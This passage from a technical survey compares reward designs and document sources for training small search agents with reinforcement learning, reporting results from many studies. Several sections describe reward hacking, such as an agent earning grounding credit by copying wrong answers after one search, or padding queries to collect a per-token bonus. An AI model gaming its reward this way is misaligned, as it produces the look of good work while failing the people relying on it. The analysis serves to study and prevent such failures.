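Jayadas, Plaat and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents*, ran the most careful comparison. They trained Qwen3.5-0.8B, a model with 0.8 billion parameters, on MuSiQue with GRPO, using three random seeds for each reward and keeping everything else the same. The three rewards were EM, F1, and the reward Chen and colleagues used for ReSearch, which is F1 except that a well-formed answer sharing no words with the reference gets 0.1.

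After 180 steps or fewer, the models trained with the EM reward averaged 27.1% exact match on the seven test sets, compared with 30.5% for F1 and 30.7% for F1 with the floor. The untrained model scored 9.2%. EM came last with all three seeds. If the reward made no difference, the probability that a reward chosen in advance would come last all three times would be 1/27, or about 4%.

However, several runs were still improving at step 180, and the EM model that trained longest recovered from 24.9% to 31.8%. Jayadas and colleagues also picked each run's best checkpoint using the same test questions they report scores on, which inflates all the scores.

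They attribute EM's weakness to GRPO learning nothing from a question when all five rollouts score 0. At the first measurement in training, only about 4.6% of rollouts were exact matches. If every question had that success rate, all five rollouts would fail on 79% of questions (0.954⁵). The real share is probably higher because some questions are harder than others. Under F1, rollouts still get different scores if they overlap with the reference answer to different degrees.

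Jayadas and colleagues did not record the spread of rewards within groups, so they offer this as a hypothesis. It would also help explain why EM is less of a problem for a 7B model on easier questions.

On multi-hop questions, the small models trained with EM ended 22.8% of their rollouts without an answer, compared with 12.7% under F1 and 5.0% under F1 with the floor. Among finished rollouts that made two searches, the EM models were the most accurate, with 38.6% correct. A rollout that reaches the length limit scores 0. A completed wrong answer also scores 0 under EM but often gets partial credit under F1, so F1 gives the model a reason to stop searching and answer.

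The table gives the average exact match (%) of the trained models in the three comparisons, over three test sets for Song and colleagues and seven for the others. The last column shows F1 with Xu and colleagues' penalties or with the 0.1 floor.

| Study | Model size | Algorithm | EM reward | F1 reward | F1 plus a small extra term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues | 7B | Reinforce++ | 36.3 | 53.0 | – |
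| Xu and colleagues | 7B | PPO | 42.2 | 39.1 | 42.9 |
| Xu and colleagues | 3B | PPO | 29.7 | 28.8 | 32.1 |
| Jayadas and colleagues | 0.8B | GRPO | 27.1 | 30.5 | 30.7 |

Neither EM nor plain F1 is generally the better reward. F1 with a small incentive to finish the rollout properly has done at least as well as EM wherever someone has tried it, though its lead is sometimes less than a point.

### Paying for format

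The 0.1 floor is one kind of format reward, which gives credit for using the markers correctly. Another version comes from the follow-up to Search-R1, in which Jin and colleagues define the reward with a constant λ between 0 and 1:

| | Correct format | Wrong format |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 1 | 1 − λ |
| Wrong answer | λ | 0 |

λ was 0.2 for the 3B and 14B models and 0.4 for the 7B models. The largest gain was at 3B, where the base model's average exact match with PPO rose from 30.3% to 38.9% and its Bamboogle score from 8.8% to 32.3%. Bamboogle's two-step questions need a second search, which requires a correctly marked query.

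In Jin and colleagues' results, the format reward lowered the average in 4 of 12 combinations of model and algorithm, by up to 2 points, although they describe the improvement as consistent. Three of the four involved instruct models, which can mostly follow a format already. A format reward had almost no effect on the instruct model that Wan and colleagues trained. A large λ is risky because the model can then rely on the format reward instead of answering correctly, and Jin and colleagues saw performance fall when they set λ too high.

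Jayadas and colleagues show how such credit can distort the training curve. In one set of runs, the model with the 0.1 floor had the highest training reward of the three (0.358) but the lowest peak exact-match rate (20.5%). Part of its reward was for well-formed wrong answers.

Jin and colleagues also tried a search-step reward. It gave an extra 0.1 when the answer was wrong but the reference answer appeared in the retrieved passages. This lowered the average score in three of four tests, by as much as 4.9 points, and raised it by 0.3 in the fourth.

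### A model as judge

A model judge avoids most of the errors in the table of sample answers, but it requires running a second model on every rollout. Wu and colleagues adopted one for MaskSearch after their two recall-based rewards failed. When Qwen2.5-72B judged the answers, the model trained with a judge scored 34.7 points higher than the one trained on recall and 19.5 points higher than the one trained on recall with the length penalty. However, Qwen2.5-72B had also given the reward in training, which favors the model trained with it.

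Wan and colleagues used a cheaper judge for training (Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite) than for testing (Gemini-2.5-Flash). The two agreed on 97.6% of answers, and a hand check of 100 test verdicts also found strong agreement. Over three runs each, the judge reward clearly outperformed F1. An even cheaper judge, GPT-5-Nano, worked equally well in training. Deciding whether two short answers mean the same thing is apparently easy for a language model. Wan and colleagues caution that open-ended questions, which have many acceptable answers of varying quality, would be harder to reward.

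Like EM and F1, this kind of judge compares the answer with the reference, so a bad reference makes the reward unreliable under all three. Wan and colleagues used a stronger model, Gemini-2.5-Pro, to check their training questions from Natural Questions, TriviaQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA, and discarded 62% of the pairs of questions and reference answers as low-quality.

Judges can also be too lenient. In *Maco-RL* (2026), which trained general-purpose agents on a mix of tasks, a judge barely penalized invalid tool calls, which contributed to repeated reward collapses in one environment. Training became stable after the developers added stricter checks, shortened the rollouts, and immediately ended any rollout that made a malformed call, giving it a reward of 0.

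### A reward that needed repeated repair

In *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Verma (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter search agent on the Search-R1 task and added reward terms when a simple answer reward was not enough. With correctness as the only reward, the agent's score stopped rising after about 2,000 steps, below that of the 3B Search-R1 model. Switching the reward to F1 and changing GRPO to handle groups with identical rewards made training more stable, but the agent still often answered from memory or ignored its search results.

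One of the biggest improvements came from changing the turn limit rather than the reward. When Verma raised the limit to four turns per question, accuracy on multi-hop questions rose by about 15 points, because the agent had been running out of turns.

Verma then replaced F1 with a sum of five terms: F1, a simple evidence reward for answer words that appeared in the retrieved passages, and penalties for each search, repeated queries and malformed calls. Between steps 500 and 1,000, the training reward rose to about 0.50, while exact match on held-out questions fell from 26.8% to 19.9%. The agent made about one search per question, and 88% of its answers counted as grounded in the passages. It could earn most of the extra credit by making one well-formed search and copying a wrong answer from a page. Training collapsed at step 1,302. Verma suspected the limit on text length and doubled it,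 but training collapsed again at step 1,416.

The repair was to multiply the extra terms by a factor that depends on correctness:

reward = F1 + F1 · σ(F1) · (grounding − search cost − repetition − malformed calls)

Here σ is the logistic function, and each term in the brackets has its own weight. The factor F1 · σ(F1) is 0 for an answer with no overlap, 0.31 at an F1 of 0.5 and 0.73 for a perfect answer, so a completely wrong answer can no longer earn credit for looking well researched. It also avoids the penalties, so a completely wrong answer scores 0 whether the rollout made one search or twenty pointless ones. Verma adds that the method fails if nearly every answer is wrong, because the factor is then almost always zero.

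Verma reports that the gated reward stopped the hacking. Tests of its parts support some of the design. With F1 alone, the agent made more and more searches and training collapsed. Without the correctness factor, training did not collapse, but the agent did worse. The runs that removed single penalties or the grounding credit never finished, so the value of each of these parts is unknown.

The final agent averaged 28.2% exact match (EM), against 33.9% for the 3B Search-R1 model. Two later evaluations of what was supposed to be the same agent, each with 500 questions per test set, gave 30.8% and 23.1%, and Verma has not resolved the difference. That 7.7-point difference is more than twice the gap between EM and F1 in the experiments of either Xu and colleagues or Jayadas and colleagues.

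## Where the search results come from during training

The reward depends on the answer, but the source of the documents determines which problems the model encounters while searching. An agent that has searched only clean encyclopedia passages has had no practice with blocked pages, irrelevant results or websites that disagree. Developers have trained search agents on a fixed copy of Wikipedia, on the live web, and on simulated search engines.

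### A fixed copy of Wikipedia

Search-R1 searches a 2018 copy of Wikipedia stored on its developers' machines. Searches are fast and free, and the same query always returns the same passages. Zheng and colleagues object that this setup assumes the collection contains everything the agent needs, which is rarely true in real research.

Zhao and colleagues found that the 2018 copy was also missing 295,331 of the supporting documents that come with HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue questions. Of the 9,000 questions in their own training set, 3,321 lacked evidence.

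The model trained with Search-R1's method answered 1,697 of these questions correctly at least once. On 831 of them, every rollout was correct, and GRPO learns nothing from a question if its rollouts all succeed or all fail. The other 866, about 10% of the training set, had both correct and incorrect rollouts, so they changed the weights. Zhao and colleagues suspect that many of the correct answers were guesses from memory, in which case training reinforced the useless searches that came before them. Some answers may also have come from other passages that state the same fact, since the check covered only the listed documents.

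Zhao and colleagues then added the missing documents and retrained four methods. Training on the incomplete copy lowered exact match by 2 to 6 points on the same tests, more than the differences between the methods. When they instead removed the questions without evidence from the training set, the gap shrank to about a point or less, so the loss came from training on questions that the collection couldn't answer.

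### Weak and strong retrievers

The retriever matters as well as the collection. In their follow-up study, Jin and colleagues kept the 2018 Wikipedia and trained the 7B base model with four retrievers. The first returned random passages, and the second, BM25, matched the words in the query. The other two used E5, Search-R1's usual retriever, with either a fast approximate search or a slower exact one. Each agent used the same retriever in training and testing.

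| Retriever | Average exact match (%) | Searching during training |
|---|---|---|
| Random passages | 24.1 | The agent soon stopped searching |
| BM25 | 35.2 | The agent searched more and more |
| E5, approximate | 37.9 | Moderate number of searches |
| E5, exact | 43.0 | Moderate number of searches |

The agent with random passages did slightly worse than the same model trained without a search engine (27.6%). It stopped searching, which made sense given the reward, since searching never helped. With BM25, the agent could make up for some of the poor results by searching repeatedly.

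The retriever changed in both training and testing, so these scores don't show which change mattered. Jin and colleagues therefore tested three of the agents with each other's retrievers and with Google. The table gives exact match (%) on Bamboogle.

| Trained with | Tested with BM25 | E5, approximate | E5, exact | Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 28.0 | 43.2 | 42.4 | 49.6 |
| E5, approximate | 24.0 | 40.0 | 44.0 | 52.8 |
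| E5, exact | 31.2 | 40.0 | 42.4 | 56.0 |

The retriever used in testing matters far more than the one used in training. The agent trained with BM25 scores 42.4% when tested with exact E5, the same as the agent trained with exact E5. Averaged over the four test engines, the three agents are within about two points of each other, or fewer than three of Bamboogle's 125 questions. The pattern is similar on a sample of SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, where scores with Google are more than double those with exact E5. On GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, no search engine makes much difference.

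During training, the retriever must be good enough that searching increases the agent's reward, or the agent stops searching. Among retrievers that are good enough, the choice seems to have little lasting effect on the agent.

### Training on the live web

DeepResearcher, built on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, has a search tool and a browsing tool. The search tool returns the title, address and a short extract for each of the top ten web results. The model can then pick addresses to open, and a separate reading agent reads those pages in segments, starting from the top. After each segment, the agent adds anything relevant to its notes and decides whether to read on. If the first segments are mostly irrelevant, it skips the rest of the page. The model in training sees only the notes, so much of the irrelevant text never reaches it.

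A rollout can include up to ten tool calls before the answer. The reward is the answer's token F1, or −1 if the format is wrong. Zheng and colleagues trained with GRPO on 80,000 questions, three-quarters of them multi-hop, after removing any that the untrained model could answer from memory.

Each training step used 256 questions with 16 rollouts each, or 4,096 rollouts, which could produce thousands of web requests at once. Zheng and colleagues spread the requests over 50 servers. Search providers limited the request rate, for example to 200 per second, and some websites blocked the crawler by returning irrelevant content or nothing. The system retried failed requests. It stored search results and reused them when a query was repeated within a set period, such as seven days, which also saved money.

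The table gives the percentage of answers that GPT-4o-mini, used as the judge, marked correct. The test used all 125 questions from Bamboogle and 512 from each of the other sets.

| Test set | Search-R1 (local Wikipedia) | R1-Searcher (web, Wikipedia pages only) | DeepResearcher (open web) |
|---|---|---|---|
| NQ | 60.0 | 52.3 | 61.9 |
| TriviaQA | 76.2 | 79.1 | 85.0 |
| HotpotQA | 63.0 | 53.1 | 64.3 |
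| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 47.9 | 65.8 | 66.6 |
| MuSiQue | 27.5 | 25.6 | 29.3 |
| Bamboogle | 57.6 | 65.6 | 72.8 |
| PopQA | 47.0 | 43.4 | 52.7 |

DeepResearcher scores highest on every set, although Search-R1 beats it on NQ and HotpotQA when the score is token F1. Zheng and colleagues conclude that training in a real web environment is a "fundamental requirement" for robust research skills, which is a stronger claim than the comparisons support.

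In the test, Search-R1 searched a local copy of Wikipedia, while DeepResearcher searched the web. This alone could explain the 15.2-point difference on Bamboogle, whose answers are not all in Wikipedia. Zheng and colleagues also tested Search-o1, an agent that relies on prompting, with no search training. It scored 38.4% on Bamboogle with local retrieval and 53.6% with web search and browsing, also a 15.2-point difference. In Jin and colleagues' experiment, switching from exact E5 retrieval to Google raised the score of an agent trained on Wikipedia by 13.6 points, measured by exact match, which is stricter.

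The comparison with R1-Searcher is fairer because both agents went online, but R1-Searcher could search only Wikipedia pages and always received a summary of the top three. It was also trained on about a tenth as many questions. It scored 7.2 points lower on Bamboogle, a difference of nine questions. A proper test would be to train the same model on the same questions twice, once with each document source, and test both versions on the web.

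### A language model as the search engine

Live search is expensive, and developers can't control what it returns. *ZeroSearch* (Sun, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) replaced the search engine during training with a language model that writes the search results.

To train this simulator, they first had a language model answer questions with a real search engine, and collected its queries and the retrieved documents. Another model judged whether each document contained enough information to answer the query, and labelled it "useful" or "noisy". They then fine-tuned the simulator to write either kind of document, depending on which label appeared in its prompt. The prompt also contains the original question and its correct answer, because the simulator may not have learned the facts. For each query, it writes five documents of about 30 words.

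The share of noisy results grows during training. At step *i* of *m*, the probability of a noisy result is

p_i = p_s + (p_e − p_s) · (b^(i/m) − 1) / (b − 1)

where p_s and p_e are the starting and final probabilities and b, set to 4, makes the increase slow at first and faster later. For the 7B Qwen models, p_s is 0 and p_e is 0.75, so the probability reaches 0.25 halfway through training and 0.46 after three-quarters of it. The idea is for the agent to learn the format and the basic task before it has to handle bad results.

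All agents used Google in the final test. The 7B base model trained with the simulator averaged 40.9% exact match over the seven sets, compared with 39.5% for a Search-R1 agent trained on Google. The scores for Qwen 3B were 34.5% and 32.8%. The simulator is about as good as Google for this kind of training, though leads this small are weak evidence that it is better. The 3B agent did worse with weaker simulators, scoring 30.5% with a fine-tuned 3B model and 31.5% with an unmodified 14B model prompted to imitate a search engine.

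For a run of about 64,000 searches, Sun and colleagues estimate a cost of $587 with Google and $71 with the 14B simulator.

Even the "useful" simulated documents are unreliable. One sample document correctly lists Tom Dumoulin second in the 2018 Tour de France but puts Geraint Thomas, who won the race, third. Because the prompt contains the final answer, the simulator could also reveal it in response to the first query on a multi-hop question, and the agent would then have no reason to make the second.

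### Offline worlds

Several 2026 projects avoid invented search results by building a document collection and searching it with an ordinary retriever. In *SearchGym*, a program generates a network of fictional people, places and organisations, and a language model writes a Wikipedia-style page for each of about 3,600 entities. For every link between two entities, the system tries 15 search queries and keeps the link only if at least five find the right page. It then builds about 41,000 questions of up to 12 steps from the remaining links. This design deliberately removes most of the noise, since every question is answerable and the model can't know the answers beforehand.

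*SearchGym* also includes results for ASearcher, another group's agent, with one version trained on local documents and one on the live web. The table compares 7B models by the percentage of answers that a model judge accepted. The models searched the 2018 Wikipedia for the seven question-answering sets and the live web for GAIA and xbench-DeepSearch, which contain harder research questions. On these two sets, they had four attempts per question.

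| Agent | Training documents | Seven sets, average | GAIA | xbench-DeepSearch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASearcher | Local | 56.6 | 26.2 | 43.0 |
| ASearcher | Live web | 54.6 | 38.8 | 32.0 |
| SearchGym | Invented world | 58.6 | 42.7 | 49.0 |

Training on the web raised ASearcher's score on GAIA but lowered it by almost as much on xbench-DeepSearch, so it had no consistent advantage even when the test was on the web. SearchGym's agent had no web access in training and scored highest on every test. However, it beat the web-trained ASearcher on GAIA by only four of 103 questions, and the clean training environment may not be the cause. SearchGym also trains on simple questions first, and its GAIA score fell from 42.7% to 34.0% when the questions came in mixed order.

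In *LiteResearcher*, Qu, Li and colleagues (2026) built a collection closer to a copy of the web, with about 32 million real pages from more than a million domains. A language model wrote questions about Wikipedia and BBC News articles. For each question, the system added related pages from the live web to the collection and deleted the source article, so the agent has to find the answer on other pages.

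One agent made 73.2 million tool calls during reinforcement learning, which would have cost between $59,000 and $243,000 using online services. A local search took about 0.15 seconds, compared with 1.5 to 2 seconds for commercial services, and opening a page locally took 0.17 seconds instead of 7.9.

The 4-billion-parameter model scored 71.3% on GAIA's text questions and 78.0% on xbench-DeepSearch when tested on the live web. AgentCPM-Explore, a model of the same size trained on the live web, scored 63.9% and 70.0%. Qu and colleagues conclude that local training matches or beats online training, but the two systems differ in other ways too. In their experiments, adding their synthetic questions to the training data raised the GAIA score by 8.1 points, more than the 7.4-point lead over AgentCPM-Explore. The results do show that an agent can learn entirely from stored pages and then work well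 on the live web.

Chu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *REDSearcher*, made a similar collection of tens of millions of documents for quick, cheap experiments, because live tools were unstable and costly. The collection contains the evidence for every question and many distracting documents. They also replaced the web addresses with invented ones so that the model couldn't learn to favor addresses that looked like Wikipedia links.

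### Does noise in training make agents robust?

One argument for training on noisy search results is that the agent will cope better with them later. Testing this requires training agents that differ only in how noisy their training results were, then evaluating them as the search results get steadily worse. None of the experiments above does this.

Jin and colleagues' retriever experiment comes closest, but it gives the idea little support. When tested with BM25, the agent trained on BM25 came first on none of the three test sets and last on two.

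Sun and colleagues compared their rising noise schedule with a constant noise probability of 0.5. Agents trained on the rising schedule scored 1.9 points higher with Qwen 3B and 1.2 points higher with Llama 3B. But for Qwen 3B the probability rose only from 0 to 0.25, averaging about 0.1 by their formula. The better Qwen agent was therefore trained with far less noise, so the result can't show that the gradual increase helped. They also tested every agent on Google, so the tests don't show how the agents would handle worse search results.

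In one of DeepResearcher's published examples, the agent rewrites its query after a poor result, but a few examples cannot show that training with web search caused this.

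## How agents learn to discard poor results and search again

An agent needs two skills to handle a poor search result. It must ignore the irrelevant passage already in its context, and it must notice that something is missing and write a better query. An outcome reward trains both skills only through the final answer. A rollout that recovers from a bad search and answers correctly scores 1, while one that copies a name from the wrong page scores 0. Over many questions, training should favor recovery.

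### Four behaviors, four examples

Zheng and colleagues describe four behaviors in DeepResearcher after training:

- **Planning.** The agent splits a multi-hop question into steps, revises the plan as it goes and sometimes merges steps.
- **Cross-checking.** It finds the right answer with its first tool call but keeps searching to confirm it.
- **Changing the query.** When the results don't fit the question, it notes the mismatch and refines its next query.
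- **Declining to answer.** When it can't find the answer, it says so.

The evidence for each behavior is one selected rollout. Zheng and colleagues give no rates and no comparison with the untrained model, so the examples show that these behaviors can occur, but not how often they do or whether training produced them. The number of tool calls rose during training at every level of difficulty, which could mean that the agent learned to check its answers or that it learned to search needlessly. The reward does not encourage the agent to decline to answer, because a refusal shares no words with the reference and scores 0, like a wrong answer.

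*Self-Assessment Reinforcement Learning for Search-State Awareness in Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) includes a failed Search-R1 rollout on a question about a castle in Lauderdale, Scotland. The question was which political office two successive occupants held. The agent found that the castle belonged to the Earls of Lauderdale, searched for their offices, and correctly wrote that the offices it had found did not fit. Instead of searching again, it answered "Earl of Lauderdale", which is a title, not an office. The reference answer is Keeper of the Privy Seal of Scotland.

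*QREF* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is the best source on how often search agents write bad queries. The researchers used 300 rollouts by WebSailor-32B, a web research agent that sends queries in batches, on BrowseComp, a test set that requires long web searches. GPT-4.1 checked each of the 1,992 batches for three faults: dropping a detail the agent had already established, being too vague, and repeating the same query in different words. Each fault occurred in more than 20% of batches, and 47% had at least one. On a sample of 100 batches, GPT-4.1's verdicts agreed well with three human raters' verdicts.

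Of the 41 rollouts without a faulty batch, 11 ended in a correct answer (27%), compared with 16 of the other 259 (6%). Some of this gap may be due to question difficulty rather than the queries, because hard questions take more searches, which give more chances for a fault.

### One score for many searches

The outcome reward doesn't show which query helped, so GRPO also reinforces useless queries in successful rollouts, like the earlier one about the Diamond Head volcano. Huang, Hou and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Outcome Rewards* that useful searches in failed rollouts also go unrewarded. If one rollout retrieves part of the evidence and another retrieves none, but both end in a wrong answer, both score 0 and the model learns nothing from the difference.

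Rewarding individual search steps is meant to supply information that the outcome reward lacks, but results have been mixed. Jin and colleagues' bonus for retrieving the reference answer mostly lowered scores, and the three step-by-step methods that Zhao and colleagues tested did not reliably beat the plain outcome reward. Designers have to decide what earns credit and which tokens receive it, and both choices affect the results.

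### Paying for another search

The simplest option is to pay the model for trying again. Dao and Le (2025), in *ReZero*, added such a reward to three others, for a correct answer, a correct format and retrieving the right passage. For a rollout with *n* searches, it amounts to

r_retry = c_2 + c_3 + … + c_n if the rollout contains a finished answer, and 0 otherwise

where each *c* is positive and may shrink with each further search.

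Dao and Le trained Llama-3.2-3B on a dataset about the Apollo 3 mission, divided into 341 passages, and held back 32 passages for testing. They also degraded some search results at random during training so that the first search would fail more often. With the retry reward, accuracy peaked at 46.88% (15 of 32) at step 250. Without it, accuracy peaked at 25% (8 of 32) at step 350. Accuracy then fell to 0% in both runs, by step 450 with the retry reward and by step 700 without it. Because the peaks differ by only seven questions and both runs were unstable, this is weak evidence that the retry reward helps.

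The reward is also easy to exploit. Requiring a finished answer stops the model from searching forever, but the model still gets the reward if the answer is wrong, the first search succeeded, or the new query repeats the old one. A model that finds the answer at once therefore gets more reward by searching again. Dao and Le also describe a reward that penalizes near-duplicate queries, but the two models in this comparison trained without it.

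### Making the agent write down what it found

AutoRefine, the agent that Shi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Search and Refine During Think*, developed, targets reading. After each search, the prompt requires the model to write a short extract of the useful information before it continues. The reward is

- the token F1 of the answer, if that is above 0
- 0.1, if the F1 is 0 but the extracts contain the whole reference answer
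- 0 otherwise.

Shi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B with Search-R1's retriever and training datasets, then removed the two additions one after the other. The table gives average exact match (%) for the base model.

| Version | Three mostly single-document sets | Four multi-hop sets | All seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extracts and the 0.1 reward | 51.2 | 32.5 | 40.5 |
| Extracts only | 47.7 | 30.1 | 37.6 |
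| Neither | 47.5 | 18.9 | 31.2 |

The extracts alone add 6.4 points, almost all on multi-hop questions. They seem to have helped mostly by leading the model to write a better second query. If they mainly helped it ignore bad passages, single-document questions would probably have benefited too. Shi and colleagues also found that the agent with extracts searched more often and retrieved the answer more often. This explanation is plausible for a 3B model, which tends to settle on one search per question when rewarded only for its answer.

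The 0.1 reward adds another 2.9 points, with gains on both kinds of question. Jin and colleagues' bonus was the same size, but AutoRefine gives it only if the model has written the answer in its own extracts, which normally requires reading as well as searching. But AutoRefine doesn't check that the extracts came from a passage, so a model could also get the 0.1 by listing guesses there.

There is some evidence that the agent learned to read selectively. Late in training, its extracts contained the reference answer about as often as the retrieved passages did, although the extracts were only 100 to 200 tokens long and the passages at least 600. When Shi and colleagues tested the agents with one to seven passages per search, AutoRefine stayed 4 to 10 points ahead of the others. Its lead was clearest with three or more passages, when there is more irrelevant text to ignore.

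### Paying for what a search adds

A search is useful only if it improves on what the model could have done without it. Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *s3*, built this comparison into the reward. They split the work between two models. A 7B searcher writes the queries, selects useful passages and decides when to stop, and a second, frozen model answers from the selected passages. Only the searcher is in training, with the reward

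GBR(Q) = Acc(G(Q, D_s3), A) − Acc(G(Q, D_RAG), A)

GBR stands for "Gain Beyond RAG". *Q* is the question, *A* the reference answer and *G* the answering model. D_s3 contains the passages the searcher selected, and D_RAG contains the top three passages from a search on the question itself. Acc is 1 if *G*'s answer contains *A* or is accepted by a judge model, and 0 otherwise.

Jiang and colleagues trained only on questions where the second term is 0, because one ordinary search is already enough to answer the others. For the training questions, the formula reduces to the accuracy of the final answer. The method therefore differs from Search-R1 in its choice of questions and its division of labor between searching and answering. The searcher can't earn the reward by remembering the answer, since it never writes one. It can earn the reward either by finding a better passage or by leaving out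 one that had misled the answering model.

The searcher needed 2,400 training questions, compared with about 170,000 for Search-R1, but Jiang and colleagues first had to run ordinary retrieval on the full set to find the hard ones. They then gave the passages each system found to the same answering model, Claude 3 Haiku. The table shows Haiku's accuracy (%) by their lenient measure, with the average over the six larger test sets.

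| Passages from | Average | HotpotQA | MuSiQue | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One search on the question | 51.1 | 50.7 | 14.0 | 55.7 |
| Search-R1, 3B | 46.1 | 45.7 | 12.7 | 50.1 |
| Search-R1, 7B | 57.8 | 62.0 | 29.3 | 55.7 |
| s3, 7B | 58.9 | 62.4 | 26.2 | 57.7 |

This is also one of the clearest tests of the outcome reward, because the same model answers every time, so Search-R1's gains here can't come from its own better reading or memory. The 7B agent's searches more than double the accuracy on MuSiQue, so training on final answers did teach it to find more useful passages for multi-hop questions, although some of the gain comes from several searches returning more text than one. On PopQA, where one search is usually enough, the 7B agent's searches add nothing, and the 3B agent's are worse than searching for the question itself.

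s3 beats the 7B Search-R1 by only about a point on average and loses to it on MuSiQue. It does better outside the training domain. On five sets of medical questions, Claude 3 Haiku scored 65.3% with no passages, 63.5% with Search-R1's and 68.3% with s3's, all from Wikipedia.

IG-Search measures the value of each query separately. In this system, Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *IG-Search*, compare the model's confidence in the reference answer *a\** after the real passages with its confidence after random ones:

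IG_t = log p(a\* | real passages at search t) − (1/N) Σ_j log p(a\* | random passages j)

Each logarithm is averaged over the answer's tokens. The *N* = 3 random sets come from other questions in the same batch, so they are about the right length but irrelevant. All earlier searches in the rollout stay unchanged.

One example question asks for the father of the father of modern experimental psychology. The search finds a page on Wilhelm Wundt that names his father, Maximilian. The log-probability of the reference answer is −1.82 with this page and −3.54 with random pages, a gain (IG_t) of 1.72. Training adds 0.3 · IG_t / |Q_t| to the advantage of each token in the query, where |Q_t| is the query's length in tokens. The other tokens in the rollout keep the ordinary GRPO advantage.

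Liang and colleagues found two ways for the model to exploit the reward. Without the division by length, it wrote needlessly long queries because every extra token earned the bonus. With full penalties for negative gains, it stopped searching. They therefore reduce negative gains to a tenth of their value. Removing this protection lowered average exact match from 43.0% to 39.1%, below the 40.3% reached with no information gain reward.

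Good queries can also get negative scores when the model can already answer the question without searching. When the question was what year the Eiffel Tower was completed, the retrieved page also mentioned 1887, when construction began. This slightly lowered the model's confidence in 1889, and the gain was −0.24. Gains between −0.5 and 0.5 therefore count as zero.

The 3B agent scored 43.0%, 2.5 points above AutoRefine. It averaged 1.3 searches on single-document questions and 2.4 on multi-hop ones, compared with 2.0 and 2.3 for AutoRefine, so it also made fewer unnecessary searches.

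### Credit for the rollout or for the query

ReZero and AutoRefine add their bonus to the score of the whole rollout, while IG-Search adds its bonus to the query. These systems differ in too many other ways for comparing them to show which placement is better. In October 2026, Huang and colleagues tested the two placements with everything else equal.

They generated 14,000 training questions from Wikidata relations and recorded the passages needed for each step. One example asks which dynasty the father of Burma's king from 1171 to 1174 belonged to. The agent needs to learn that the king was Naratheinkha, that his father was Narathu, and that Narathu belonged to the Pagan dynasty. Coverage φ is the share of steps for which the agent has retrieved the supporting passages, so finding the first and third gives 2/3. Each search earns the coverage it adds:

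e_t = max(0, φ(t) − highest φ before search t)

Repeating a successful search earns no extra reward, which closes the loophole in ReZero's reward. In the shared version, the rollout's reward becomes its F1 plus 0.25 · Σ_t e_t, and all its tokens get the same resulting advantage. The local version compares e_t with the values from other rollouts on the same question at the same search step, and adds the scaled difference to the advantage of the query's tokens only.

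The table gives average token F1 (%) on the seven test sets for Qwen3-4B. "Answer match" gives credit when a retrieved passage contains the final answer. In the last row, Huang and colleagues kept the local credit but shuffled it among rollouts, so that queries received credit computed for other queries.

| Search credit | Coverage | Answer match |
|---|---|---|
| None (outcome reward only) | 51.25 | 51.25 |
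| Local | 54.34 | 53.51 |
| Local, shuffled | 52.22 | 50.39 |

Shared coverage credit scored 52.64, so the same information adds 1.4 points when the whole rollout shares the credit and 3.1 when the credit goes to the query responsible. The shuffled runs support this reading, since giving the credit to the wrong queries loses most of the benefit. Coverage beats answer match mainly on multi-hop questions, where an intermediate page may be essential without containing the final answer. Unlike answer match, however, coverage needs annotated questions. Huang and colleagues also used these seven test sets while developing the method, which may inflate its lead.

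The benefit of the local coverage credit came mainly from groups whose rollouts had different scores, although a common argument for search-step rewards is that they help when every rollout in a group has the same score. Applying the credit only to same-score groups lowered performance by 2.27 points, while applying it only to the other groups lowered it by 0.32. Both restrictions also reduce the total credit, so the comparison is not exact.

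### Query variety and recall during training

Lee and colleagues measured how searching changes over the course of training. Their method, SARL, adds a review after the model has answered. The model rereads its rollout in a fresh context, lists what the question requires, and judges whether its searches covered everything. If not, the review goes back into the rollout and the model continues. The reward is

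R = r_final · 0.8^(n−1) + 0.5 · r_assess

where r_final is the outcome reward and *n* the number of reviews. r_assess is 1 if the answer is right after the review, −0.1 if it was wrong and stays wrong, and −2 if the review turned a right answer into a wrong one. The factor 0.8 discourages repeated reviews, because the trained agent has to work without them.

During training, SARL's 7B agent came to write more than six distinct queries per question. Document recall, which measures how much of the relevant evidence the searches returned, also rose, though only modestly on the hardest set. Lee and colleagues trained AutoRefine and ReSeek, an agent that judges its own progress during the search, on the same questions with a limit of 32 turns. Both wrote fewer distinct queries as training continued, and their recall barely changed. AutoRefine fell to less than one search per question (0.79 on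 HotpotQA). Lee and colleagues attribute this to the text it has to write at every turn, which makes long rollouts unstable. AutoRefine's gains may therefore depend on short rollouts.

SARL averaged 42.9% on ten test sets, as judged by GPT-4.1, compared with 34.2% for Search-R1. Searching more isn't enough to explain this gain, since ReSeek searched more than SARL on all seven multi-hop and research sets but averaged 30.8%. The opportunity to continue after answering doesn't fully explain it either, because when Lee and colleagues replaced the reviews with random verdicts, the validation score at the end of training was 41.2% instead of 55.5%. SARL took 2.3 times as long to train as Search-R1.

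### Better queries or better reading

Most of these experiments report one score for both finding evidence and using it. Huang and colleagues measured the two skills separately on 1,200 held-out questions with known evidence. Local credit raised average coverage from 27.5% to 32.0%, while searches per question rose only from 2.45 to 2.55. The number of questions for which the agent found no evidence fell from 616 to 551. But among questions with equal coverage, the agent trained with local credit did not consistently answer better than the one trained on the outcome reward alone, so there is little sign that it learned to use evidence better. This comparison is rough because the two agents reach a given coverage on different questions.

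One would expect this from a reward that goes only to query tokens. Only the outcome reward trains reading, and the QREF experiments suggest that agents still have a lot to learn about reading results. Chen and colleagues left WebSailor-32B unchanged and added two helper models, one that rewrites its queries before the search and one that removes irrelevant results afterwards. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

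| Helpers | BrowseComp | BrowseComp-ZH (Chinese) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.8 | 19.0 |
| Result filter only | 13.5 | 15.2 |
| Query rewriter only | 12.9 | 22.8 |
| Both | 17.6 | 25.3 |

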